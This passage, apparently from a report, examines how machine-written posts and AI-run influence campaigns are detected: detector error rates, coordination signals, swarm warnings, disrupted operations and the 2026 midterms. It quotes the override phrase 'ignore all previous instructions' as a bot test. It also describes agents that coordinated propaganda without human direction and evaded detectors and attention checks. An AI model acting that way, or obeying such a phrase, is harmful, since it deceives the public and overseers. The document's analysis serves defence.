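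Detection depended heavily on accidental differences in *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026), a study of short social media posts about disasters. The researchers retrained part of an existing detector to tell original human posts from a language model's posts about the same facts. Its AUC was 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A crude classifier that used only seven surface features, such as a post's length and whether it contained a hashtag or a link, scored 0.78. When the researchers removed hashtags, links and similar marks from the posts and retrained the detector, its AUC fell to 0.59.

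More realistic training examples improve detection. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, had two models imitate real Reddit and Telegram users in 17 languages, replying at the same points in the same discussions. The best classifier they trained had an AUC of 0.97 on single messages from users it had not seen. On a separate collection of Twitter bots that had revealed themselves as bots, however, the best of their classifiers reached only 0.72, and existing detectors scored between 0.54 and 0.62. Classifiers apparently learn patterns specific to particular models and prompts, and recognise text from others less well.

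Their best classifier also did worse on short messages, with an AUC of 0.99 on messages of more than 150 characters and 0.92 on those under 50 characters, or about nine words at most. A reply like "good luck with that" contains very little evidence of whether a person or a machine wrote it.

### Measuring predictability

A language model writes by sampling likely tokens, so its text is usually predictable to another language model. A predictability test runs the text through such a model, records the probability of each token given the ones before it, and combines these probabilities into a single score called perplexity.

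Low perplexity, which means that a language model found a text predictable, suggests that a machine wrote it. If the model gave the three tokens of a very short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, multiplying their inverses gives 2 × 4 × 8 = 64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 4 equally likely tokens. A more surprising text, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64, has a perplexity of 16.

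But people can also write predictably, and an unusual subject can make machine-written text look surprising. Binoculars, a free detector that researchers often use for comparison, is designed to account for the subject. It divides a passage's perplexity by a second figure, which measures how surprising one model's predictions for that passage are under another model.

Such refinements can make a large difference to the people whose writing the software judges. *Style as a Confound* reports how several detectors judged the same academic texts, all written by non-native writers of English before ChatGPT. Some detectors flagged fewer than 1% of the texts as machine-written, and others flagged nearly all of them. Detectors that relied on simple token statistics did worst.

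Short texts cause trouble because the score is an average, and averages of a few tokens vary more than averages of many, just as small polls vary more than large ones. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out the consequences. If a threshold wrongly flags 1% of human texts that are 200 tokens long, its false positive rate for texts of *n* tokens is:

false positive rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 × √(*n* / 200))

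Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For a text of 50 tokens, √(50 / 200) is 0.5, and 2.33 × 0.5 is about 1.16. About 12% of the curve lies above that point, so the false positive rate rises from 1% to 12% only because the texts are shorter.

The formula assumes that human writing has the same average score at every length, which was true for Binoculars. A Binoculars threshold meant to flag 5% of human text flagged 29% of human passages of 10 tokens (seven to eight words) in a test on encyclopedia articles, news and product reviews.

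Setting a separate threshold for each text length can hold the false positive rate at about 5%, but the detector then misses most short machine-written passages. At that rate, Binoculars caught 11% of machine-written passages of 10 tokens, 22% at 50 tokens and 59% at 200. Janga and Zhan therefore suggest that detectors should return "not enough text" at lengths where they can't catch a useful share of machine writing. If that share were set at 80%, all three detectors tested would have had to return "not enough text" at every length up to 200 tokens.

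### Watermarks

A developer can make its model's text easier to recognise by adding a watermark as the model writes. In one common design, software uses a secret key and the preceding text to divide the vocabulary into two halves before each token, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count how many tokens came from the favoured half and check whether there are more than in ordinary writing, where about half do.

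If 120 of a text's 200 tokens come from the favoured half, that is strong evidence of a watermark, because chance would produce at least that many only about 3 times in 1,000. For 12 of 20 tokens, the same 60% share, the probability is about one in four. Anyone can therefore calculate a watermark test's false positive rate in advance, without samples of human writing, but the test still needs a reasonably long text.

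Zhou and Zhan point out that watermarks also depend on the cooperation of model developers or platforms, and that editing can weaken them. Many open models add no watermark. Finding a watermark is good evidence that a model wrote a text, but not finding one is almost no evidence that a person did.

### Model-written replies on X, Bluesky and Reddit

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) tested how well classifiers can tell model-written text from human text in short political and social posts. They took real posts from X, Bluesky and the Reddit forum r/politics and had nine open models write one-sentence replies in the style of particular users. Eight were small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the ninth was a Llama model with 70 billion. The researchers then trained classifiers on equal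 numbers of human and model-written replies and tested them on replies not used in training.

When the models had only a description of the user to work from, the classifiers were right at least 85% of the time for every model and platform. After the researchers tried several ways of making the replies more lifelike, accuracy was still 70% to 80%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Replies on X were the hardest to tell from human ones, and replies on Reddit were the easiest.

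Pagan and colleagues trained a second type of classifier, using features that people can interpret, to learn what distinguished the models' replies from people's. A score for toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language, was among the most useful features for nearly every model. On X, the numbers of hashtags and emojis also helped at first. After the researchers made the replies more lifelike, these mattered less and average word length became the strongest clue. Differences in emotional language shrank but did not disappear, so tone was harder for the models to copy than the use of hashtags and emojis.

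Pagan and colleagues also measured how close in meaning each reply was to the real user's reply, on a scale where 1 means identical. On Reddit, the typical score fell from 0.25 to 0.20 as the replies became harder to detect. When they instead chose replies for closeness in meaning, the score rose to 0.36, but the replies were not consistently harder to detect. They conclude that sounding human and saying what a person would say are competing goals for current models.

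This is weaker evidence that lifelike replies go off topic. Two people can give different but equally sensible answers to the same post, and the study compared each reply with only one person's answer. An influence operation also needs only replies that fit the discussion and support its message, whether or not they match what a particular user would have said. The study did not measure whether the replies did either.

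The 70–80% accuracy may also be higher than a moderator could expect, because each classifier was trained on labelled replies from the same models it was tested on, and a moderator rarely knows which model an account uses. But these classifiers judged single sentences, and an account that has posted for months provides much more text.

### Judging whole conversations

A detector can also analyze a whole exchange. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) turns Jones and Bergen's five-minute Turing tests into a test for software. Each of its 557 items contains two transcripts from the same game, one with the human witness and one with the machine, and the software has to pick the human.

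GPTZero, a commercial detector that relies mainly on predictability, was right 89.4% of the time when it saw only the witnesses' messages. The best language models were the next most accurate. The table compares them with the people who played the original games.

| Judge | All pairs | Machine had no persona | Machine had a persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.9% | 95.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 93.4% | 57.6% |
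| Human interrogators | 54.6% | 68.5% | 39.9% |

The persona of a slang-using young person misled language models as well as people. Hager and colleagues suggest that language models judge what a witness says and how coherent it is, both of which a persona prompt can change. GPTZero measures statistical traces in the wording, and the persona hardly affected its accuracy. It was trained to recognise the writing of language models, which ELIZA is not, and it identified ELIZA only 59% of the time. Both language models in the table recognised ELIZA every time.

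Smaller and older language models were poor at detecting machine-written text, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-3.5 did worse than guessing. Giving Claude Opus 4.6 more time to reason improved its accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Longer conversations were not consistently easier to judge.

The comparison between people and software is uneven because the people had to hold two live conversations under a time limit, while the software read finished transcripts. Choosing between two transcripts is also easier than judging one, and GPTZero's accuracy fell to 77.4% when it had to classify each witness separately. Moderators usually face the harder task, because they have one suspicious account and no matching human to compare it with. The interrogators were also trying to expose the machine, so their questions may have drawn out clues that ordinary political conversation would not.

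### False positives on short posts

The best commercial detectors make very few mistakes on longer texts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tested the June 2026 versions of three of them on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as machine-written, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. All three caught at least 99% of the passages that models wrote from a simple prompt.

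Few forum posts are that long. Independent tests on shorter texts are scarcer and mostly small, and their results vary widely. The largest, by Zhou and Zhan, used 6,000 human-written posts about disasters, including 3,000 that a model had proofread. In May 2026, *Synthetic Sources?* reported a test of Pangram and GPTZero that included 50 human-written Reddit posts. An unsigned web report, *Is Pangram useful?* (2026), tested Pangram on one person's tweets and on short passages from English translations of the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas.

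| Detector | Human text | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OSM-Det, a free detector for social media | 6,000 disaster posts | 37.8% |
| Binoculars | The same posts | 1.4% |
| Pangram | 109 tweets, average 34 words | 2 (1.8%) |
| Pangram | 271 passages from Aquinas, average 36 words | 13 (4.8%) |
| Pangram and GPTZero | 50 Reddit posts | 0 |

A low false positive rate isn't enough to make a detector useful. Binoculars flagged only 1.4% of the human-written disaster posts, but it caught only 1.8% of the machine-written ones, which is close to guessing. OSM-Det was also close to guessing, because although it caught 39.0% of the machine-written posts, it raised many more false alarms.

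The figures for the commercial detectors are encouraging but imprecise. Both 0 errors in 50 posts and 2 in 109 are compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 6%. In an earlier test, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) also found low false positive rates. On human passages under 50 words, they ranged from 0% to 2.5% for Pangram and from 0% to 3.3% for GPTZero, depending on the type of text.

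The companies are cautious about very short texts. Originality.ai refused to score some of the passages under 50 words. Pangram (2025) says it no longer gives verdicts below that length, although the unsigned test obtained some in March 2026. Such limits would leave many forum posts unchecked. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, a 2026 study, could score only posts with at least 200 characters of text. Even in the later of its two periods, 58% of posts in its comparison communities were too short.

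Rewriting also makes detection less reliable. When models imitated a particular author's style, the three detectors in Epoch AI's test missed between 10% and 18% of the passages. In the test by Jabarian and Imas, after a commercial tool reworded machine-written texts, GPTZero missed about half or more of them in most categories, while Pangram still caught nearly all. Detectors and rewriting tools change often, so these results may not hold for long.

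### When most accounts belong to people

A detector's flags, like forum members' own accusations, can be mostly wrong, even when its false positive rate is as low as 5%. Suppose a forum has 10,000 accounts, of which machines run 500. A detector catches 80% of the machines and wrongly flags 5% of the people:

- Machines flagged: 500 × 0.80 = 400
- People flagged: 9,500 × 0.05 = 475

More than half of the 875 flagged accounts belong to real people. With only 100 machines on the forum, the same detector does much worse:

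| | 500 machines | 100 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Machines flagged | 400 | 80 |
| People flagged | 475 | 495 |
| Share of flagged accounts that are machines | 46% | 14% |

When fewer accounts are machines, the same detector has fewer machines to find and slightly more people to flag by mistake. The chance that a flag is right therefore depends on how common machines are, which a moderator usually doesn't know. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% while still catching 80% of machines would raise the share of correct flags to 81% if 500 of 10,000 accounts were machines, and to 45% if 100 were.

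Jabarian and Imas recommend deciding how many false accusations are acceptable, then setting the detector's threshold to match. In their test, only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing many more machine-written texts. The test texts ranged from short reviews to excerpts from novels, so a forum would have to check this result on its own members' older posts.

Requiring two detectors to agree could also help. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* ran two detectors on 1.77 million web pages from before capable language models existed. Of these pages, 5,278 were flagged by both, close to the 5,422 expected if the detectors' mistakes were unrelated. If the same were true of two detectors that each wrongly flag 5% of people, both would flag only 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of people, or about 24 of the forum's 9,500. Requiring agreement would also miss more machines. If the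 detectors' successes were unrelated too, both would flag 64% of the machines, or 320 of 500, so 93% of the accounts flagged by both would be machines. But the web page result may not hold for short posts, and two detectors that respond to the same quirks of style would make the same mistakes.

How a moderator combines the detector's results for an account's posts matters just as much. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of human posts, and a forum bans anyone with a single flagged post. If the errors were independent, a person's first 20 posts would all pass with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the forum would ban about 64% of its human members by their 20th post. In practice, the errors would probably cluster on people with an unusual writing style, so the forum would ban fewer people but wrongly flag the same members repeatedly.

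Averaging the scores of an account's posts works much better than judging each post separately. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of 20 posts from each account in the collection of Twitter bots, one of their classifiers reached an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.72 for single posts. That collection contains older bots that had revealed themselves, and the researchers warn that more advanced bots could be considerably harder to detect.

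A detector that is too unreliable to judge individual accounts can still help estimate how many machines a forum has. In the example, 875 flags are 375 more than the 500 expected if all 10,000 accounts were human. Replacing a human account with a machine raises the expected number of flags by 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, so 375 extra flags suggest 500 machines. But the estimate is sensitive to the false positive rate. If that rate were 6% instead of 5%, the same 875 flags would suggest only about 370 machines.

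### Why readers miss what software finds

In the group experiment by Yan, Jin and colleagues, software identified most of the agents that participants could barely tell from people. Pagan and colleagues explain such results by saying that readers mostly notice whether a post is plausible on the surface, which a model's post usually is. A classifier compares the post with thousands of labelled examples and adds up many small differences. Average word length was one of the best clues on all three platforms, though no reader would notice that someone's words were slightly longer than other people's.

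Trokhymovych and colleagues say that nobody should use their classifiers to ban accounts automatically and that a person should review any punishment. But a moderator who only rereads the flagged post has nothing but the text to judge from, like any other reader. They may clear a machine-written post because it sounds natural, or confirm a false accusation because the software flagged the post. A useful review needs evidence that the detector did not have, such as the person's explanation or the account's behavior.

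Even a correct flag only shows that a model produced the wording. The writer may have used the model to translate a sincere opinion or correct the grammar. Some forums allow this, and others, including ChangeMyView, require people to disclose it. Tests for machine-written text also miss paid propagandists who write their own posts.

Detectors are probably most useful against long posts full of facts, which give the software the most text to examine. Such posts also made the models so persuasive in the experiments. One-line replies are much harder to check. They leave little room for argument, but a large number of them could still make an opinion look more popular than it is.

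## Detecting accounts and campaigns

A one-line reply gives a text detector very little to analyze, but there is also evidence in when the account was opened, the device and internet connection used to open it, when it posts, whom it follows and which arguments it joins. Platforms can see all of this, and outsiders can see some of it. Reddit's systems caught 21 of the Zurich team's 34 accounts even though, according to the researchers, no member of the forum had voiced a suspicion.

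A text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a text. Evidence about an account helps to show whether it is inauthentic, meaning that it misrepresents who runs it. The Internet Research Agency ran inauthentic accounts without AI, and an authentic account can post AI-written text. News stories about "bots" often don't distinguish inauthentic accounts from AI-written text.

### Signals from a single account

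Registration and login records are probably the hardest evidence to fake in bulk. Most platforms ask for an email address or phone number, and each login reveals an IP address and some information about the device. If forty accounts that supposedly belong to strangers in different towns all log in from the same phone, one operator probably runs them all.

Only the platform holds these records, but it can publish part of them. *IGNORE ALL PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS* (Day, Jezierska and Woodgate, 2026) reports that when X began to show where accounts were based, several popular accounts that posted about American politics, including "TRUMP_ARMY_", turned out to be in other countries. A foreign location proves little by itself, since some Americans live abroad.

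Account creation dates are often public. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a set of X accounts that posted false complaints that hackers had stolen their owners' ChatGPT data. Some of these accounts, along with others from a second cluster, quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025, had few or no followers and had posted only a few times. Many real people also open an account, post a few times and stop, so none of these facts would mean much without the others.

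Other signals take longer to build up. Real people sleep and go to work, while simple bots used to post at fixed intervals around the clock. Real people also tend to follow friends, colleagues and local institutions, many of whom follow each other. A newly built network of fake accounts may have few connections to accounts outside it.

Language models weaken some of these signals much more than others.

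| Signal | What looks suspicious | What a language model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated text | Many accounts post nearly the same sentences | A great deal, because each account can word the message differently |
| Profile | Copied or empty biographies | A great deal, because inventing a new biography costs almost nothing |
| Posting rhythm | Fixed intervals, no nights off | Little by itself, though the software around an agent can vary its timing |
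| Followers | Few links to real people | Little at first, though an account that converses well may win real followers |
| Shared purpose | Accounts push the same story at the same time | Little, because a campaign has to spread its message |
| Registration and login | Shared devices or connections, accounts opened in batches | Nothing |

Researchers have also built experimental botnets that made network-based detectors much less accurate, as Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*.

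### Finding accounts that act together

Repeated text used to be the easiest sign of a campaign to find. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* applied a typical detection method to tweets with the hashtags #StopTheSteal, about the 2020 US election, and #Plandemic, about Covid. Software turned each tweet into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then scored how similar each pair of lists was, with 1 meaning identical, linked the pairs that scored at least 0.9, and sorted the linked tweets into groups.

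This produced 14,213 campaign tweets for #StopTheSteal and 11,905 for #Plandemic. Most of the groups were tiny. Only 2,276 of the #StopTheSteal tweets and 1,563 of the #Plandemic tweets were in groups of at least five tweets.

A language model can reword a message so freely that the copies no longer reach the similarity threshold of 0.9. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them, but it would also link people who independently express the same opinion in similar words. The method is therefore much less useful against an operation that rewrites every post.

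Timing can link accounts when wording does not. Suppose two unconnected people each post 10 times a day, at random moments in 16 waking hours (960 minutes). Each of the first person's posts has about a 10 in 960 chance of falling in the same minute as one of the second person's. That makes about 0.1 coincidences a day, or three a month. Two accounts that post in the same minute 60 times in a month almost certainly have something in common.

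Accounts that post together may only share an interest in the same football team or a habit of commenting on the same televised debate. Large platforms also contain so many pairs of accounts that rare coincidences are bound to happen. 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so a pattern with a one-in-a-million chance of arising by chance in any given pair would still link about 50 innocent pairs. Investigators therefore look for larger groups of accounts that match in several ways, such as posting together and sharing the same obscure links.

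*Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* gives a reason to expect such patterns. The study compared astroturfing campaigns, which pose as grassroots movements, from several continents and political systems and found them very similar. Its explanation is that the people who run the accounts are doing a job and, unlike real activists, don't care about the cause. Many of them therefore spend little time giving each account its own personality or habits, and their employers can't afford to supervise them closely.

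That explanation may not apply to language models, because a model can write the thousandth personality in as much detail as the first. The study's other argument holds up better. Any information campaign has to coordinate its messages, and coordination is hard to hide whoever writes them.

### The fox8 botnet

Text detectors performed poorly on an early network of accounts that used ChatGPT. Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University described the network, 1,140 Twitter accounts they called fox8, in 2023. They found it by searching for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing a request. The operator had carelessly let the accounts' software post these refusals as ordinary tweets.

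The accounts also used stolen pictures, replied to and retweeted each other, and promoted suspicious cryptocurrency and news websites. According to the Observatory on Social Media's *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), the best text classifiers of the time could not distinguish these accounts from human ones, but their coordination revealed them.

Fox8 is weak evidence about later networks. Its operator had not filtered out the model's refusals, and a search for a phrase from those refusals could only find networks whose operators made the same mistake.

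### Adding up weak signals

Text detectors may still help if investigators combine scores from many posts instead of judging each post separately. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) scores single messages with a text classifier, then adds up the scores by user, period and topic to find "micro-campaigns", short bursts of artificial messages around a subject.

An invented example shows why this can work even with a poor detector. Suppose people write 200 posts about a local tax in an hour, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of human posts. It will flag about 10, and rarely more than 16. Now suppose machines write 50 of the 200 posts and the detector catches only 40% of them. The expected number of flags is:

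150 × 0.05 + 50 × 0.40 = 27.5

One flag would be too little evidence to ban an account safely, but 27 or 28 in an hour would be a strong sign that something had changed. Counting the flags per user could then show whether they came from a few accounts or many.

Grimme tested the method by having a GPT model write messages and mixing them into real streams of posts. A classifier based on RoBERTa, an older language-processing model, worked best of the several tested. The method recovered clear patterns from the simulated campaigns. When it was applied to real posts from the 2024 US presidential election, it showed increasing amounts of AI-generated content, and coordinated activity across users, periods and new topics.

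The election result is harder to interpret than the simulation, because nobody knows which of the real posts came from machines. Ordinary people were increasingly using chatbots to write in 2024, which could also have raised the amount of AI-written text. The detector's error rate might also change. If a debate makes thousands of people post the same formal-sounding quotation, the number of flagged posts may jump without any campaign. Investigators can therefore use the method to decide where to look, but they need account data to establish who is behind a burst of flagged posts.

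### The argument about AI swarms

Grimme's method and the search for coordination both depend on accounts having something in common. In January 2026, 22 researchers, including Schroeder, Cha, Menczer and David Rand, warned in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*) that future operations could hide much of what their accounts share. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories and work towards a shared goal while varying what they say. The agents adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can operate on several platforms.

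Their main concern is false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, which is often sensible because ten people who reached the same conclusion separately provide more evidence than one. But if one operator runs ten accounts that agree, they provide no more evidence than a single post. A swarm could create this false impression of agreement in many communities at once, using each one's slang.

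Schroeder and colleagues describe other dangers. A swarm could harass a journalist or candidate with thousands of different messages that look spontaneous. It could test many versions of a message and keep those that work best. It could also fill the web with text that developers later use to train new models. Pro-Kremlin websites already seem to be attempting this, according to the article. Schroeder and colleagues present most of these harms as dependent on how platforms and governments respond.

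Schroeder and colleagues use the Internet Research Agency to show the limits of manual influence operations. In its 2016 Twitter campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could overcome limits of cost and speed. But if the people who saw the content were mostly those who already sought out such material, cheaper and better writing would not necessarily reach anyone else.

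Agents are at least technically able to coordinate. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a simulated version of X with 50 agents, 10 of them instructed to promote an invented candidate and 40 playing ordinary users. The 10 coordinated without human direction, and a version with 500 agents gave consistent results. But the ordinary users were also language models, so the simulation can't show how people or a platform's security staff would react.

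*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, a reply from October 2026, accepts that swarms are a plausible near-future development but argues that the threat depends heavily on local politics, using Mali and Ethiopia as examples. Models have less text to learn from in many African languages, which may make fully automatic operations less convincing in those languages. The paper therefore predicts that near-term operations will use AI to produce content in volume and rely on people for local knowledge, credibility and judgement.

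DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that generative AI can increase the quantity and improve the quality of foreign campaigns, but that it remains uncertain whether these campaigns influence public opinion. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University think opinion may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with Jackson and Hendrix (2026), they describe a study of Storm-1516, a Russian operation that invents stories and uses influencers to spread them until real people repeat them.

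The study followed 11 stories about the supposed luxury purchases of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. One claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewellery. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before, so the researchers could count how often people did afterwards. In the week after a story appeared, posts about it made up an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy on X.

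Linvill argues that such a large share can mislead politicians about what the public cares about. But keywords alone don't show whether a poster believes the Cartier story or is mocking it, since a post that debunks the story also contains the word. Storm-1516 also relied on influencers with existing audiences, which a swarm of new accounts would not have.

Schroeder and colleagues don't expect any defence to stop swarms completely. They want platforms to monitor coordination constantly and submit to outside audits, so that attacks cost more and fail more often. They prefer monitoring coordination to judging whether posts are true, but admit that real grassroots movements also act in sudden bursts. They also propose an international network of researchers that would collect evidence and publish verified reports. They are warier of using AI agents to answer a swarm, because a government could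 use them to drown out its critics.

### Operations that companies have caught

Most public evidence about real operations comes from the companies whose products the operators used. In June 2026, OpenAI reported on two sets of ChatGPT accounts that it had traced to China. The operators of the first, which OpenAI calls "Data Center Bandwagon", posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. Those behind the second, "Tech and Tariffs", criticised US trade and technology policy. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts in Russia that promoted a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of other people's work.

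Anthropic reported in April 2025 on an influence-for-hire service whose operators used Claude both to write comments and to decide when each account should like, share or ignore a post. Meta's report for the first quarter of 2025 described a Romanian network of 658 Facebook accounts that commented on politicians' and news outlets' posts.

| Operation | What the AI did | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| Influence service for hire (2025) | Wrote comments and directed more than 100 accounts | Contact with tens of thousands of real accounts, but no viral posts |
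| Romanian network (2025) | Not established | Most comments drew no response from real users |
| Data Center Bandwagon (2026) | Wrote short comments, made and edited images | No evidence of spread beyond the operation's own activity |
| Tech and Tariffs (2026) | Wrote short comments, drew cartoons | Little or no engagement for most posts |
| International Burke Institute (2026) | Wrote promotional posts and replies | Few views for typical posts; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |

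Of the three OpenAI cases in the table, the Russian one seems to have reached the most people, and it depended least on AI. ChatGPT wrote posts advertising the institute, but the institute's authority came from its website, the borrowed experts and an index that ranked countries by "sovereignty". Real people may also have represented it at conferences. The Telegram channels' 10,000 followers may include fake accounts, so the channels may have fewer readers than that.

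The data centre campaign shows that an account's authenticity and the truth of its posts are separate matters. Its comments linked to legitimate news stories about electricity prices, and OpenAI acknowledges that the operation exploited existing public concerns. Many Americans made the same complaint under their own names. OpenAI depends on data centres and was a target of the connected accounts, so it has an interest in how people see critics of the company and of data centres.

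Model companies have evidence that nobody else has. OpenAI could read prompts in Chinese that asked for comments by invented Americans, and work reports the operators had uploaded for editing, then search for the resulting posts. Links between operations are harder to prove. One X account from the Tech and Tariffs operation had posted images of the Philippine president that also appeared in a campaign described in OpenAI's *Operation “Nine–emdash Line”* (2025), but OpenAI doesn't consider this enough to show a connection.

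These cases are a biased sample of all operations. A company can read its own customers' prompts, but not those of someone who runs an open model on their own computer. OpenAI notes that China's strategy for such work emphasises Chinese open models on local machines. Careless operators are also easier to catch, so the average undiscovered operation may be more skilful than the average one in these reports. But a campaign that reaches millions of people attracts more investigators, so large successes should be harder to hide than small ones. We therefore can't assume that the low engagement in the table is typical, but this doesn't imply that the hidden operations are doing well.

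Fewer people may now be looking for these accounts and campaigns. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October that cooperation between the US federal government, the states and industry had weakened before the midterms.

Some operations have begun to resemble swarms. In September 2026 the New York Times reported that AI agents had for the first time run whole networks of fake accounts with little human help, on Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok. The agents opened accounts, posted and responded to each other, according to the German summary *KI-Agenten betreiben offenbar autonome Netzwerke falscher Social-Accounts* (Wannenmacher, 2026). The report named Iran, China and two private Israeli companies. One of the companies, IntelEye, said it had bought 10,000 accounts for tests, and agents reportedly ran about 1,000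 of them. It denies conducting influence operations.

The purchase shows how an operator can get around the difficulty of registering accounts in bulk. But the networks were fairly crude, and Meta said its automatic systems had already removed many of the accounts. Much of the attribution also relies on statements from unnamed officials.

Two Six Technologies' commercial study *More sophistication, less slop* used machine learning to identify pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X from 2024 to 2026. It found that operators were making accounts behave more like people, and using AI for pictures and translation, instead of flooding the platform with text. Even so, Bernhard (2026) concluded in *Einflussnahme auf Landtagswahlen* that "Matryoshka", an established Russian campaign that spread fake news reports before German state elections, still reached almost nobody.

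### The 2026 midterms

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI wrote messages for official campaigns, created faces for invented influencers and probably generated a false accusation against a Senate candidate. These cases differ in who concealed something and what they concealed.

Campaigns used AI most openly in text messages. They hired companies whose chatbots talk with voters, and some of these bots imitate the candidate's way of speaking. According to *AI Bots Are Impersonating Political Candidates In Midterm Text Message Campaigns* (Prior, 2026), a person almost always writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the voter answers. One company, Convos, had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and about 50 by July 2026.

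Another, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. That is about one conversation for every 100 texts, so most people apparently ignored the bots, though a few chatted with them for hours.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that the bots work from material the campaign has approved, record what voters care about, and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI", used them because they could listen to more people than his staff could. Critics in the industry worry that a voter could provoke a bot into saying something appalling in the candidate's voice.

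AI writes these messages, but a real campaign is responsible for them. They mislead voters only if the voters think the candidate or a volunteer is writing them.

*Fake Avatars Flooding Social Media* (Media Confidential, 2026) reports that the New York Times identified at least 304 TikTok accounts that used AI-generated people to promote Donald Trump or "America First" messages. Trump reposted content from at least one of them. Many of the accounts had disappeared by April. The count does not show who made the AI-generated people or how many voters they influenced.

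Foreign activity was harder to assess. Before the midterms, *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) cited people familiar with US intelligence who considered Russia the most aggressive of the three. But it was unclear whether the three countries were using AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude to target the vote itself.

Cyabra, a company that looks for online manipulation, said that in some periods of Georgia's race for governor, including the week of a debate, as many as one in four replies on X came from accounts it classified as inauthentic. WSB-TV's *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026) adds that hundreds of accounts attacked both candidates and showed signs of coordination, such as posting within seconds of each other.

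The figure is a peak share of accounts, so it does not mean that AI wrote a quarter of the replies. A few busy accounts could have written a large share of them. The figure's accuracy depends on how often Cyabra mistakes real people for fakes, especially when most accounts belong to people. Posting within seconds is also weaker evidence that an account is fake during a debate, when thousands of viewers react to the same remark. Cyabra did not establish who ran the accounts or whether they were in the United States.

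The false video about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, seems to have reached far more people than the posts in OpenAI's reports. It appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began, and accused him of sexual abuse. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026), more than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Researchers at the network analysis company Graphika and elsewhere linked the video, which was probably AI-generated, to Storm-1516. The group had spread a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president, in 2024.

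The next morning Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to people who asked about it, though Storm-1516 may not have planned this. Before journalists have had time to check a new rumour, it can be almost the only material on a subject. A chatbot that searches the web may then present it as an answer, without the suspicious account name that might have made a reader on X doubt it.

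None of this required a convincing conversation. One video reached more voters than networks of commenting accounts did, at least among the cases investigators found. It is unknown how many viewers believed the video or changed their vote because of it.

### Challenging a suspected machine

People who suspect an account is automated sometimes test it by replying "ignore all previous instructions" and asking for something absurd. In a widely shared screenshot, an account with a Russian flag, which had been arguing about the war in Ukraine, answered such a request with a cupcake recipe. Day and colleagues reproduce the screenshot but note that nobody has verified it.

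They defend the practice as a peaceful way for users to expose bots in public. If the account belongs to a person, the worst likely result is confusion. Judges who used the trick in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests also tended to reach accurate verdicts. But the trick can't reliably show that an account is human, because a model may ignore the request and stay in character, and readers may then wrongly trust it. Day and colleagues expect this to become more likely as models improve. A recipe doesn't prove that the account is a bot either, since a person may post one as a joke.

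Online surveys have a similar problem. Researchers add attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular answer, to catch people who click without reading. Sean Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of such checks, so a test that only requires careful reading no longer separates people from machines.

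### Proving that a person is there

Forums could instead ask people to prove they are human once, when they open an account. Under a proof-of-personhood scheme, an organisation checks that an applicant is a real person who has not already registered, then issues a digital credential. Cryptography can let the person show a forum that they have a valid credential without revealing their name. The forum could then limit each person to one account, which would make a network of 1,000 accounts much more expensive.

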